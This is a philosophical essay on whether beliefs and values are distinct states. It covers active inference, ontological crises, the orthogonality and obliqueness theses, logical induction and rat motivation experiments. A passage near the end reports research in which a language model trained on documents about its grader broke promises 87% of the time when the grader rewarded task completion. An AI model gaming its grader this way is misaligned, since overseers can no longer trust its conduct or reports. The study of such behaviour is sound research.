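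G(plan) = D_KL[Q(outcomes | plan) ‖ P*(outcomes)] + expected ambiguity

Q is the agent's prediction of what the plan will lead to, and P* is the preferred distribution. The divergence between them is the plan's *risk*. Ambiguity is high if the plan leads to situations in which the agent can't tell what it will observe. Recent versions, such as the one in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), subtract a third term for *novelty*, which favours plans that teach the agent how its environment works.

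Suppose an animal's preferred distribution gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food a probability of 0.1. It can search the woods, where it expects to find food with probability 0.7, or the meadow, where the probability is 0.4. It can see clearly whether it has found food, so there is no ambiguity, and we can ignore novelty. The risks are

- woods: 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.15
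- meadow: 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.75

The woods have the lower score, so the animal goes there. (Many models also leave some room for chance. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes the common rule of choosing each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G), which would send this animal to the woods about 64% of the time.)

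So far, an expected utility maximiser would agree. But suppose the animal also knows of an orchard where it would find food 90% of the time and a store where it would certainly find some. The orchard matches the preferred distribution exactly, so its risk is 0. The store's risk is ln(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11, so by this measure the store is worse than the orchard, even though food is certain there.

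To see where the difference comes from, we can use the logarithms of the preferred probabilities as utilities. Food then has utility ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and no food has utility ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. Risk turns out to be

risk = −(expected utility) − (entropy of the predicted outcomes)

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is 0 for a sure thing and highest when all the outcomes are equally likely.

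| Plan | Chance of food | Expected utility | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 40% | −1.42 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Woods | 70% | −0.76 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Orchard | 90% | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Store | 100% | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

An expected utility maximiser would go to the store. The animal that minimises risk goes to the orchard, because the uncertainty there is an advantage that outweighs the small chance of going hungry.

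This is less strange than it sounds if the animal could resolve the uncertainty. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies the theory to household energy use, rewrites risk plus ambiguity as expected utility plus information gain, with the signs reversed. The animal would learn whether the trees are bearing fruit by going to the orchard. Suppose the orchard were instead a machine that the animal knew released food at random 90% of the time. The animal would have nothing to find out, the plan's ambiguity and total score would both be 0.33, and the store would score better.

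The size of the utilities also matters here, unlike in expected utility theory, where doubling the walker's utilities changed none of the choices. If we double the gap between the animal's utilities for food and no food, the preferred probability of food rises from 0.9 to about 0.99. The risk is then about 0.13 for the orchard and about 0.01 for the store, so the animal switches to the store. The preferred distribution therefore has to include how much the animal wants food compared with how much it gains from uncertainty, and a ranking of the outcomes doesn't include this.

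The bonus for uncertainty can also cause mistakes. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, trained simulated agents to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite corner in four moves. Some agents had a target square for every move. The others knew only the final target, and they sometimes rated plans that failed above plans that worked.

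For example, suppose the preferred distribution gives the target square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. One plan, which the agent knows will work, spends three moves on other squares, at a risk of 4.6 each, and reaches the target on the fourth, at a risk of 0.08, for a total of about 13.9. The agent has hardly tried a second plan, so it thinks it is equally likely to be on any of the nine squares after each move. The risk is then about 1.9 per move, or 7.6 in total. The second plan gets the better score, meaning the lower risk, because the agent has no idea where it leads.

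Torresan and colleagues note that this pushes agents to try neglected plans and so learn more about the grid. In most episodes, at least 60% of the agents without intermediate targets still reached the corner. When the agents had one definite target for each move, all ten reached it in every episode from the eighth onwards.

### Two theories under one name

Junker and colleagues argue that this way of choosing plans makes predictive processing a different theory. In the *optimistic* version, everything is a prediction, and firm predictions of good outcomes drive action. In the *preference* version, the agent predicts each plan's outcome and compares it with a separate set of preferences. They think the optimistic version does abolish desires, but the preference version reintroduces them.

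Suppose a woman on a diet is offered cake. In the optimistic version, she has to predict firmly that she won't eat it. In the preference version, she can correctly foresee that she would enjoy the cake and still choose the salad, because the plan that includes the salad scores better overall. The preference version also accounts easily for the cold walker, since her estimate of her temperature can be an accurate 35°C while her preferred distribution is centred on 37°C.

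Standard computer models of this kind store the agent's picture of its environment in two tables. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each state, and table B gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each plan. A third table, C, stores the agent's preferences. The models have rules for updating A and B as observations come in, but most have no such rule for C.

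Ryan Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing levels of description. They grant that the equations contain no term labelled "desire", but argue that some terms encode what the agent desires and how strongly, so desires reappear when we describe the agent psychologically. Similarly, a bank's database may contain only columns of numbers, but one column can still record people's debts.

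Smith and colleagues confine this claim to models of decisions, and say that models of motor control needn't include desires. They also simulated an agent that leaves a dark room either because it prefers what is outside or because it wants to find out what is there. So the preferred distribution doesn't contain everything that motivates such an agent. An agent with no preferences would still explore. Once it had learned all it could about a place, it would stop visiting, even though neither its preferred distribution nor its tendency to seek information had changed.

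Recent technical work mostly keeps preferences separate from predictions. Nuijten and colleagues use one distribution for how the agent expects the future to unfold and another for the states it wants, and they say the second can be understood as a reward in another form. They also explain that an agent can overrate a plan if it treats its goal as a fact. Suppose someone assumes that she will be rich next month and asks what must have happened. If she owns a lottery ticket, the best explanation may be that it won, so buying tickets looks like a good plan. Researchers call this optimistic inference, and to avoid it, an agent has to take into account that wanting an outcome doesn't make it more likely.

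*Active Inference* (2026), a paper on how to assess agency in AI systems, states that the framework keeps the traditional structure of beliefs and desires. In this framework, the belief-like states are the agent's estimates of hidden facts, and the desire-like states are its preferences over observations.

Krupnik disagrees that the division is necessary. He treats desire as a chain of inferences that starts with how well things are going for the agent, as shown by its feelings, and ends with how much confidence to place in each plan. At the top is a general preference to go on existing as the particular creature it is. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* also proposes that feelings adjust precision, so that people see their surroundings as full of invitations to act. This may well describe how desires work from moment to moment, and why a hungry person notices a bakery. But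 confidence in a plan is still confidence that it will lead to an outcome the agent prefers. Krupnik explains how a preference gains and loses force, but his account still assumes that the agent has one.

### What "prior belief" means

Friston and his colleagues often call the preferred distribution a prior belief. In a 2022 textbook that Junker and colleagues quote, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that their approach "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". If they mean this literally, the preference version is a one-kind view after all.

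Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" is a technical term in this literature for any probability distribution over states, whatever the agent uses it for. On that definition, preferences are beliefs, but saying so is uninformative. Similarly, Anscombe's shopper and detective both have grocery lists but use them differently.

A better test is how each distribution responds to evidence. Suppose the animal starts out expecting to find food on 90% of days, with as much confidence as ten days' experience would give it. It then searches for 100 days and finds food on 20 of them. By the usual rule for learning frequencies, it should now expect food on (9 + 20) / (10 + 100) of days, or about 26%. In the standard models, its preferred distribution still gives food a probability of 0.9. If the 0.9 were a belief about how often the animal finds food, it would be much less accurate than the 26% estimate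 the animal already has.

If the 0.9 were a belief about what normally happens to creatures of this sort, 100 bad days might not change it, because they aren't normal, but evidence about other animals should change it. An animal that saw nearly all its kind go hungry should then start to prefer hunger, which is absurd and which the models don't imply.

Resistance to evidence isn't enough to make a state a desire. In Sobel and Copp's example, Jim would keep believing that 2 + 2 = 4 whatever he saw, but he doesn't want 2 and 2 to make 4. Preferences also don't have to be permanent. According to *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024), a model of someone pointing at targets on a screen might switch its preference to a new target as soon as the person has selected the old one, even though the person hasn't discovered that the old target was unlikely. The preferred distribution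 is like a desire because the agent measures its plans against it and doesn't revise it merely on finding that the world is different.

The best way to defend the literal reading would be to show that agents can learn preferences the same way they learn facts. Sajid and colleagues built such a model in 2021. Their agent first explores, then comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. Junker and colleagues illustrate this with a visitor to an Italian village with one restaurant. She orders at random and keeps count. Suppose there are two dishes and she starts with an imaginary count of one for each. If she orders spaghetti three times and risotto once, her preferred distribution gives spaghetti (1 + 3) / (2 + 4), or 67%. She therefore orders it more often, which raises the figure further, until she eats spaghetti every night.

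How the food tastes plays no part in this. Real diners can tell after one bite that they dislike something, and they can get tired of a dish they have eaten all week. In the simulations, an agent that ran into obstacles more often than it reached its goal learned to prefer the obstacles. Junker and colleagues conclude that a theory of this kind has two options. If preferences follow the same evidence as predictions, the agent will end up wanting whatever it expects. If they don't, the agent needs a separate way to learn values, as dualists would expect. This seems right about learning from frequencies, but people might still learn what they value from other evidence, such as the pleasure and disgust that Wentworth and Lorell discuss.

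Beliefs can also shift preferences in a subtler way. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) show that many derivations in the field assume that states and observations are linked in the same way in the agent's preferred distribution as in its model of the world. Suppose a lamp is lit 80% of the time when there is food and 20% when there isn't. If an animal's preferred distribution gives food a probability of 0.9, then under this assumption it must give a lit lamp a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. No preference about food could raise this above 0.8. But if the animal learns that the lamp is right 95% of the time, the preferred probability of a lit lamp rises to 0.86, even though that of food is still 0.9.

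In these models, learning a fact about the lamp changes how much the agent prefers to see it lit. This looks like a change in instrumental value, since the preference for food stays at 0.9. But many models define preferences only over observations, which makes it less obvious which preferences are basic. Champion and colleagues treat the preferred distribution as a target outside the agent's model of the world, and they criticize earlier papers for using nearly the same symbol for an observation's preferred probability and its predicted one. Some of the apparent unity of belief and desire may come from that notation.

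Gregory's view is compatible with these models. He could say that the preferred distribution records what the agent believes it has reason to bring about, and a belief about reasons needn't change when the agent learns how often it finds food. The models do count against Clark's stronger claim that a desire is a prediction of what will happen, at least for agents that compare plans.

These models are less informative about whether the brain stores predictions and preferences separately. A programmer can put preferences in a separate table, but that doesn't show that a brain does the same. Friston's most general claim, the free energy principle, is that anything that keeps itself in existence will behave *as if* it had a model of its surroundings and reduced free energy. As Junker and colleagues point out, on one reading this applies to oil drops as well as people, and it doesn't restrict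 what mechanism is inside. A brain could satisfy the principle with separate stores for predictions and preferences, or with a single network in which the two overlap.

The models also take for granted the list of outcomes the agent has preferences over. The animal's table has one entry for food and one for no food. If the animal learned to tell ripe fruit from rotten fruit, it would have to divide the 0.9 between them, and the formula for expected free energy doesn't determine how.

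## Do values change when an agent's concepts change?

Conditioning works on a fixed list of possibilities. It can't split one possibility into two, as an animal does when it learns to tell ripe fruit from rotten fruit. It also can't replace the whole list, as chemists did when they stopped explaining fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Utilities are assigned to possibilities on the list, so when the list changes, it may be unclear how the old utilities should apply to the new one.

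In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo used this point against the dualist picture. He objected that expected utility theory treats goals and beliefs as entirely separate, although real agents represent both with the same concepts. When an agent revises those concepts after learning something, its goals change along with its beliefs. The forecast of rain did not change the walker's utility for a dry hike, but only because the walker's concept of a dry hike stayed the same.

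This is a stronger case than the earlier ones for beliefs affecting final values, because it doesn't rely on wanting one thing as a means to another. But it covers only some changes of belief, since most news, like a weather forecast, doesn't revise anyone's concepts. It also doesn't show that beliefs and values are the same kind of state. Anscombe's shopper and detective both write "butter", and if shops started using that word for two different products, both men would need to rewrite their lists, but they would still use them for different purposes.

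### Doubting that there are souls

Suppose Ruth cares about the salvation of people's souls for its own sake, and then comes to doubt that anyone has a soul. A dualist about beliefs and values can say that her values haven't changed. She may still think that a world with saved souls is better than a world with lost ones, but now be confident that she lives in neither. Similarly, someone who would love to see a unicorn can still want to after learning that there are none.

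But Ruth probably thought of the soul both as what felt a person's joys and pains and as what made him the same person throughout his life. Suppose her father, once a serious scholar, now has dementia and happily watches cartoons all day, which he would have hated to foresee. When Ruth believed in souls, caring about her father meant caring about the one soul that had been the scholar and was now enjoying the cartoons. Now that she no longer believes in them, she has to ask whether she cares more about his present happiness or about the life he had wanted to lead. Her old utilities don't settle this, because she had never separated the two.

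Ngo sometimes goes further and claims that for humans, having a goal is often roughly the same as having a deep-rooted belief that achieving it would be good, where "good" is a vague idea that people seldom examine. He therefore expects the pressure that simplifies an intelligent agent's concepts to simplify its goals too. One reader replied that his own goals had become more complicated each time he grew wiser. Another pointed out that a dog seems to have more complex goals than a single-celled paramecium, and a person more complex than a dog. These are good objections to the prediction that goals get simpler, but not to the claim that goals depend on concepts.

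The first reader also objected, more basically, that a goal isn't a description of the world, so a better description shouldn't change the goal's core. He thought the agent should just reinterpret the goal as faithfully as it can in its new terms. Researchers have tried to work out how an agent could do that.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes the ontological crisis that can occur when an agent replaces the ontology in which its goal is defined. The goal may have no clear meaning in the new ontology, and the agent then can't plan until it works out what the goal means there. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum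 model in which atoms aren't basic, or don't appear at all, it needs another way to tell whether it has succeeded.

One could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this because the inputs are only a stand-in for the changes people want in the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate the inputs.

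He proposes a map from the new model back to the old one. For each new state s, the map gives the probability φ(t | s) that s corresponds to the old state t. The agent then calculates

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summed over all old states t

To find the map, the agent looks for translations between the old and new models that let each stand in for the other. It translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict what an action would do, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the two models' predictions of what it will see. It picks the translations with the smallest total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

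De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map he found matches the ends with the ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matches the new middle cell with the old second or third cell, each with a probability of about one half. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as we would expect.

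The same map gives a stranger result if the agent's goal was to stand in the third of the four cells.

| Old goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent now gives the middle cell half the value of the fourth. But its old goal could have meant either "the third cell from the left" or "one step from the right-hand end", which were the same cell in the old corridor but are different cells in the new one. Ruth has the same difficulty with her father.

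De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at de Blanc's institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), has a deeper objection. She thinks the translation would be easy if the new model agreed with the old one and only added detail, because each new state would then fall under exactly one old state. But changes in physics haven't just added detail, and even the change in the corridor example doesn't. Getting from one end of the corridor to the other takes three steps in the old model and four in the new one, so no map can make the two models agree about every move.

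Any translation therefore distorts something. An agent could measure the distortion and minimise it, as de Blanc's agent does, but Taylor asks why we should trust one measure over another. She thinks choosing a measure looks more like having a preference than following a rule of rationality. The corridor example supports her view, because an agent that cared about its distance from the right-hand wall should use a different map from one that counted cells from the left.

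One reader replied that the failures so far are only weak evidence that the problem has no solution, and that someone might yet find a general procedure for moving between any two ontologies. Taylor says she would change her mind if someone did. But such a procedure would still have to choose between two readings of a goal that the agent had never had reason to distinguish. Even if it chose consistently, that wouldn't show that the agent had valued the chosen option all along.

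### Translating, refining and replacing a value

A dualist can also reply that values are about things, not about our concepts of them. *Ah Motiva 2* discusses someone who likes blueberries. To value them, he has to be able to refer to them, which depends on his eyes, hands and memory of where they grow. The essay concludes that a human value is spread across much of the mind, which counts against the mind having separate parts for beliefs and values. But reference can also keep a value stable. If he values the berries themselves, botanists can revise everything he believes about them without changing what he values. Similarly, people wanted water long before they knew it was H2O, and went on wanting it afterwards.

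This reply works well for berries and water, which exist, but less well for souls. Three things can happen to a value when concepts change.

An agent *translates* a value, rather than changing it, if it describes what it values in new terms but still ranks all its old options the same way. Someone who wants a warm house and learns that heat is the motion of molecules still prefers the same houses.

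An agent *refines* a value if it splits one outcome into several and gives them different utilities. Suppose a forager gives a bowl of wild berries a utility of 6 and an apple 5. She then learns that there are two equally common kinds of berry, and gives a bowl of the first kind 8 and a bowl of the second 4. If she doesn't know which kind is in a bowl, it is still worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 to her, so none of her old preferences has reversed. But she now prefers an apple to a bowl of the second kind.

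Whether this is a value change depends on where the 8 and the 4 came from. If she has always liked sweet things and the second kind is sour, "a bowl of berries" left out sweetness, which she already cared about. Her 6 was an average, and she has only learned a fact. If nothing she cared about before favoured one kind over the other, she has acquired a new final value, even though it fits with her old ones.

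An agent *replaces* a value if it reverses how it ranked outcomes it could already fully describe, or if it drops the value and adopts another. If Ruth stops caring about salvation and starts caring about happiness on earth for its own sake, her final values have changed, even if losing a belief triggered the change.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Perhaps Ruth always cared about people, and souls were only her theory of what people are. Then her doubts about souls are like the discovery that water is H2O, and most of her concern carries over. If she cared about souls as such, she has to replace the value or live without it. Her earlier choices could fit either description.

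Some values are easier to apply to new concepts because they don't depend on a list of outcomes. In another example from *Ah Motiva 2*, people value deciding things by parliamentary procedure, which they can apply to a question that nobody had thought of when they set up the parliament. Even this value depends on what its holders can understand. The essay adds that a parliament that doesn't understand new technologies and new ways of thinking will lose power to people who do.

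A dualist can accept all of this and still hold that beliefs and values are distinct. When a new concept leaves a gap in someone's values, the concept doesn't determine how the gap is filled. For example, two people who stopped believing in souls could come to care about different things. But the dualist can claim that learning never changes final values only if she limits the claim to learning that leaves the agent's concepts unchanged.

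### The orthogonality and obliqueness theses

Taylor uses ontological crises to support a broader claim, which she published in 2024 as an alternative to the orthogonality thesis. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom states it, that thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also defends a stronger form, that building an intelligent agent with a strange goal involves no extra difficulty beyond the computing that the goal itself requires.

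Taylor calls something in an agent "orthogonal" (literally, at right angles) if it is basically independent of intelligence, and "diagonal" if it converges to a single point as intelligence increases. Defenders of orthogonality tend to think an agent has orthogonal values and diagonal beliefs. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that agents don't generally divide into orthogonal and diagonal parts. Much of what is in them changes as they become more intelligent, but different agents need not end up in the same place. She guesses that values are only about three degrees from diagonal, and one reader guessed sixty, but she admits that it is unclear what this angle would measure.

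People in this debate often argue past each other because some are talking about which agents are *possible* and others about which are *likely*. Ngo reads the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possibility, and thinks it is compatible with a strong tendency for intelligent agents to give up goals that depend on confused ideas like souls or phlogiston. A reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* similarly said that goals and intelligence need not be mixed together, though they may be in a given agent. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues that some goals are impossible for a given agent, because an agent smaller than its world has no room for some concepts. A commenter replied that the strong thesis already allows for this, because it excludes goals that are too hard to compute.

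*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that in a competitive world, agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open are likely to outlast the others. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that learning changes an agent's values. Intelligent agents could come to share certain goals without any agent changing its own, just as a population of moths can get darker over generations without any moth changing colour.

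To answer the update question, Taylor therefore needs arguments about what happens within a single agent as it learns and thinks.

### Agents with limited time to think

Taylor's first argument starts from bounded rationality, the rationality of agents with limited time, memory and computing power. Nobody could calculate expected utilities over every possible history of a complex world, so agents of modest intelligence don't have tidy credences and utilities. Taylor expects more intelligent agents to come closer to having them, partly because inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off.

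Suppose the diner whose preferences among three restaurants form a cycle cares about these tastes for their own sake. If she has a table at the Chinese restaurant, she would pay a little to swap it for one at the Bangladeshi restaurant, a little more to swap that for one at the Afghan restaurant, and a little more to go back to the Chinese. She would then have the same table and less money. Noticing this gives her a reason to change at least one preference, although she has learned nothing about food. But she could break the cycle in several ways, and intelligence doesn't determine which she should choose. Her values change as she thinks, and another diner could think just as well and end up with a different ranking.

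A reader asked why a limited agent's goals should have to be manageable, since people often want things they can't get. Taylor answered that she was thinking of what an agent needs in order to have a goal. Animals that can't do mathematics, for example, don't value elegant proofs. Another reader objected that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still reach any consistent set of values. Taylor agrees that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, so her argument counts more against the strong orthogonality thesis than against Bostrom's.

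The argument is also a limited problem for dualists. It shows that reasoning can make values, much like beliefs, more consistent, so dualists can't claim that reasoning never changes final values. They can still claim that facts don't determine values.

Taylor adds that people who think harder tend to notice symmetries. Someone who cares about suffering in her own town may find that she can't name a difference that makes suffering elsewhere matter less, and come to care about that too. Taylor finds it hard to see how this could be a factual discovery added to unchanging values. A dualist could say that the woman had always cared about suffering as such and was mistaken about distance. But if she had always cared more about her neighbours and only now found this arbitrary, it seems more natural to say that her values have changed.

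### Logical induction

Taylor's most precise argument uses logical induction, the theory behind Demski's view of utility, which describes how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved or disproved. A logical inductor runs a betting market on these claims. Programs place bets, new programs keep joining, and a theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs. The price of a bet on a claim is the inductor's probability for that claim. For example, before anyone has calculated the trillionth digit of pi, a bet that it is 7 should eventually cost about 10% of its payout.

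Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent theory of arithmetic of the usual kind has statements it can neither prove nor refute, so the prover never settles bets on them. Two logical inductors can give such a statement different probabilities forever, so even their beliefs needn't converge. Each inductor still revises its probability as its programs find connections with other claims, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable.

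Taylor then imagines adding a symbol for utility to the inductor's language. The inductor's estimates of how good outcomes are become prices in the same market as its other estimates, and they change with further thought in the same way. So the inductor seems to have no separate component that holds its values and stays fixed during further thought.

Whether a change in an agent's estimate is a change in its values depends on why the estimate changed. Suppose an agent's rule is that pressing a red button is worth 1 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd and 0 if it is even. The agent values a press at 0.5 until it calculates the digit, and then at 1 or 0. Its rule hasn't changed, so this isn't a value change, and neither was the walker's response to the forecast.

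The case is different if the rule depends on an undecidable statement. The agent can never calculate what a press is worth, and its estimate will depend partly on accidents, such as the order in which programs joined the market. It is hard to say that the agent is discovering a value it already had. A reader objected that nobody can compute a goal like this, so it is already an exception to the strong thesis. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help an agent that can't tell which of its goals are like this.

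A bigger weakness is that Taylor chose to put the utilities into the market. An engineer could use a logical inductor for an agent's beliefs and store its utilities in a separate program that never changes. Taylor replies that the belief part would still contain opinions on undecidable questions, which would work a little like values because one can trade beliefs for values without changing an agent's choices. But the possibility of that trade turned out to be poor evidence about what is inside an agent. She also reports that researchers tried for some time to recast logical induction as ordinary conditioning and failed, which makes it harder to write down an agent's starting opinions once and for all. So logical induction shows how an agent *could* fail to divide into fixed values and improving beliefs, but not that every agent fails to.

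### Dividing up the possibilities

Sara Aronowitz argues that a person's values depend partly on how she divides up her options. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. Masha sincerely no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or mild?", and the question affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly holds her old values.

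Aronowitz argues against a simple theory based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take in which situations. According to this theory, people value whatever their brains reward, and the way they sort situations and actions may reflect their values but isn't part of them.

She grants that this can be true of a robot. A robot built to get out of a hedge maze quickly needs only a floor plan, whereas one that trims the hedges has to record their height. In both cases the designer can use the goal, the surroundings and the amount of computation required to work out the best way to divide up the world. But people's ways of dividing up the world also come from language, culture and habit. In one experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it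 when someone changed direction, which is also when French speakers tend to use a new verb.

Aronowitz's theory changes how we should describe some mistakes. Hamza cares about birds and is choosing windows. He sorts the windows into single- and double-glazed and buys the double-glazed, which are slightly safer for birds. He knows that windows with a visible coating are much safer, but he doesn't think of sorting them that way. On the simple theory, he has the right values but plans badly. Aronowitz thinks that if he regularly overlooks such distinctions, he is ambivalent about birds. Zaid, by contrast, doesn't care about birds, but after planning many things with his bird-loving brother, he begins to sort things the way his brother does. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds. If so, people can begin to acquire values by learning distinctions.

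Her evidence shows that these divisions affect choices and don't simply follow from current rewards. The claim that they are also part of what a person values is less secure. A French speaker can notice changes of direction without valuing them. If someone pointed out Hamza's mistake, he would probably be annoyed and want to exchange the windows, which suggests that he cared about birds all along. If Masha could eat a cheeseburger without any unease, her question about lunch looks more like a habit than a value.

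Aronowitz isn't sure that her verdict on Zaid is intuitive. She also limits her argument to agents who can't consider every possibility, since in Jeffrey's theory the way an ideal agent divides up the options doesn't affect their desirability. For humans, her argument makes it harder to give a simple answer to the parts question. Even if one part of the brain stored all of a person's rewards, explaining that person's choices would also require knowing which distinctions they draw.

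### Training language models on descriptions

Researchers can test some of these ideas on language models by changing only their training text. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on documents about people who use AI chatbots. The documents described the same tasks but gave the users different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them.

The training changed the copies' choices as well as their answers to questions about users. In one game, a copy starts with $10 and can send some of it to another player, who receives triple the amount sent and may return part of it. When they had no record of the other player, copies trained on exploitative users expected less back and sent less.

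Changed beliefs about means could explain this, since sending money pays only if the other player returns enough. Other results are harder to explain this way. After seeing a chatbot user's record of ten generous exchanges, copies trained on exploitative users and copies trained on helpful ones both expected about $15 back if they sent everything, but the first group sent $3.70 and the second about $8.60. When repayment was impossible, the second group still gave chatbot users more on average, though the first group's results varied considerably between training runs. But the first group may have learned that such users would misuse the money, which could lead an agent to give less without any change in its final values.

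In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained a late version of OpenAI's o3 model on documents about what its automated grader rewards. The model broke a promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. Beliefs about means easily explain this difference, because a model that already wanted a high grade would change its behavior in the same way.

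## Do animals and people learn facts and values by separate processes?

Beliefs about means might also explain why a dog stops barking after someone jabs it with a hot poker, since the dog may now expect barking to bring another jab. The reader who proposed this in the comments on Wei Dai's post added that an animal's basic values rarely change. In his view, evolution builds in a liking for food and warmth and a dislike of pain, and experience only teaches the animal what leads to them. His opponent found this implausible because a dog decides whether to bark in an instant, which leaves little time to recall the poker, estimate the odds of a jab and weigh them against the pleasure of barking. The pain may just have made it harder for anything to set off a bark.

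An experimenter could find out who is right about a given dog. Suppose the dog brushes against the poker while it isn't barking and finds that the poker is now cold. If the dog was quiet because it expected barking to bring the poker and disliked the poker, it should start barking again straight away. If the jab only weakened the urge to bark, the dog should stay mostly quiet until it has barked a few times without pain. The experimenter could also leave the poker hot but jab the dog equally often whether it barks or not. A dog that understood this would have no reason to keep quiet.

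Ordinary choices leave it unclear where beliefs end and values begin, but these tests change one ingredient at a time.

### Two tests for rats

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues used both kinds of test on rats. In the devaluation test, a rat first learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, lets the rat eat some pellets, and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few rounds, the rat refuses the pellets. The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn from pressing that it now leads to something unpleasant. If the rat presses less than before, it must be combining what it learned first, that pressing brings pellets, with what it learned later, that pellets are no longer worth having.

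In the contingency test, the rat still wants the pellets, but pressing no longer affects its chance of getting one. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses. The experimenter then gives it the same chance in every second when it doesn't press. A rat that repeats whatever came before a pellet should keep pressing, because pellets follow presses as often as before, while a rat that keeps track of what pressing achieves should stop.

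| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What it means if the rat presses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation | How much the pellets are worth | Pressing earns pellets | Pressing depended on the rat's wanting pellets |
| Contingency | Whether pressing makes a difference | How much the pellets are worth | Pressing depended on what the rat expected it to achieve |

After moderate training, rats press less in both tests, and psychologists call their behaviour goal-directed. After long training, they often keep pressing for pellets they would refuse to eat, which psychologists call a habit. *Of goals and habits* describes habit learning as robust and needing little computation, but inflexible when the surroundings change.

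Goal-directed rats behave as we would expect if beliefs and values were separate states. One state represents what pressing the lever leads to, another represents what the food pellets are worth, and an experimenter can change either one alone. This is better evidence that the mind has separate parts for the two than that they are different kinds of state, because the second could still be a belief that pellets are good.

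The sickness also seems to make the taste itself unpleasant, which would be a change in a final value. This is less obvious, because one could say that the rat always disliked feeling sick and has only learned that pellets cause it. But someone who comes down with a stomach bug after eating oysters may find oysters disgusting for years, even if she knows that the bug was to blame. Her disgust can't come from a belief that oysters will make her ill, because she doesn't believe that. The experience changed what she likes, but not by changing her beliefs about what causes what.

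### A lever that became attractive overnight

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational 'Wanting'*, changed how much rats wanted a taste without giving them any new experience of it. Twelve rats learned that whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would flow through a tube into their mouths. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

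Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the brain's signals of a severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out again, without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it. They pushed it down over 1,000% more than on any previous day. This much salt had always disgusted them, so they couldn't have learned that it would now taste good. Their interest in the other two levers didn't change, and the salt lever lost its appeal again once their sodium levels had recovered.

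*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes similar experiments in which other salt-deprived rats drank a bitter or sour liquid that had once been mixed with salt. The liquid no longer contained any salt, and the rats hadn't tasted salt since the shortage began.

Nothing in the salt-lever experiment changed the rats' picture of the world, since that lever had always come before that taste. What changed was how strongly they wanted the taste. In the model Robinson and Berridge use, the pull of a cue (leaving aside anything that comes later) is

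pull = r + ln κ

Here r is the value the animal has learned to associate with the cue, and κ (kappa) depends on the state of its brain and body. If r is −2 and κ is 1, the pull is −2 and the rat backs away. If a salt shortage raises κ to 20, the pull becomes −2 + 3 = 1 and the rat approaches. The sugar lever didn't become more attractive, so κ is presumably specific to salt. That makes it look much like a measure of how much the rat currently wants salt.

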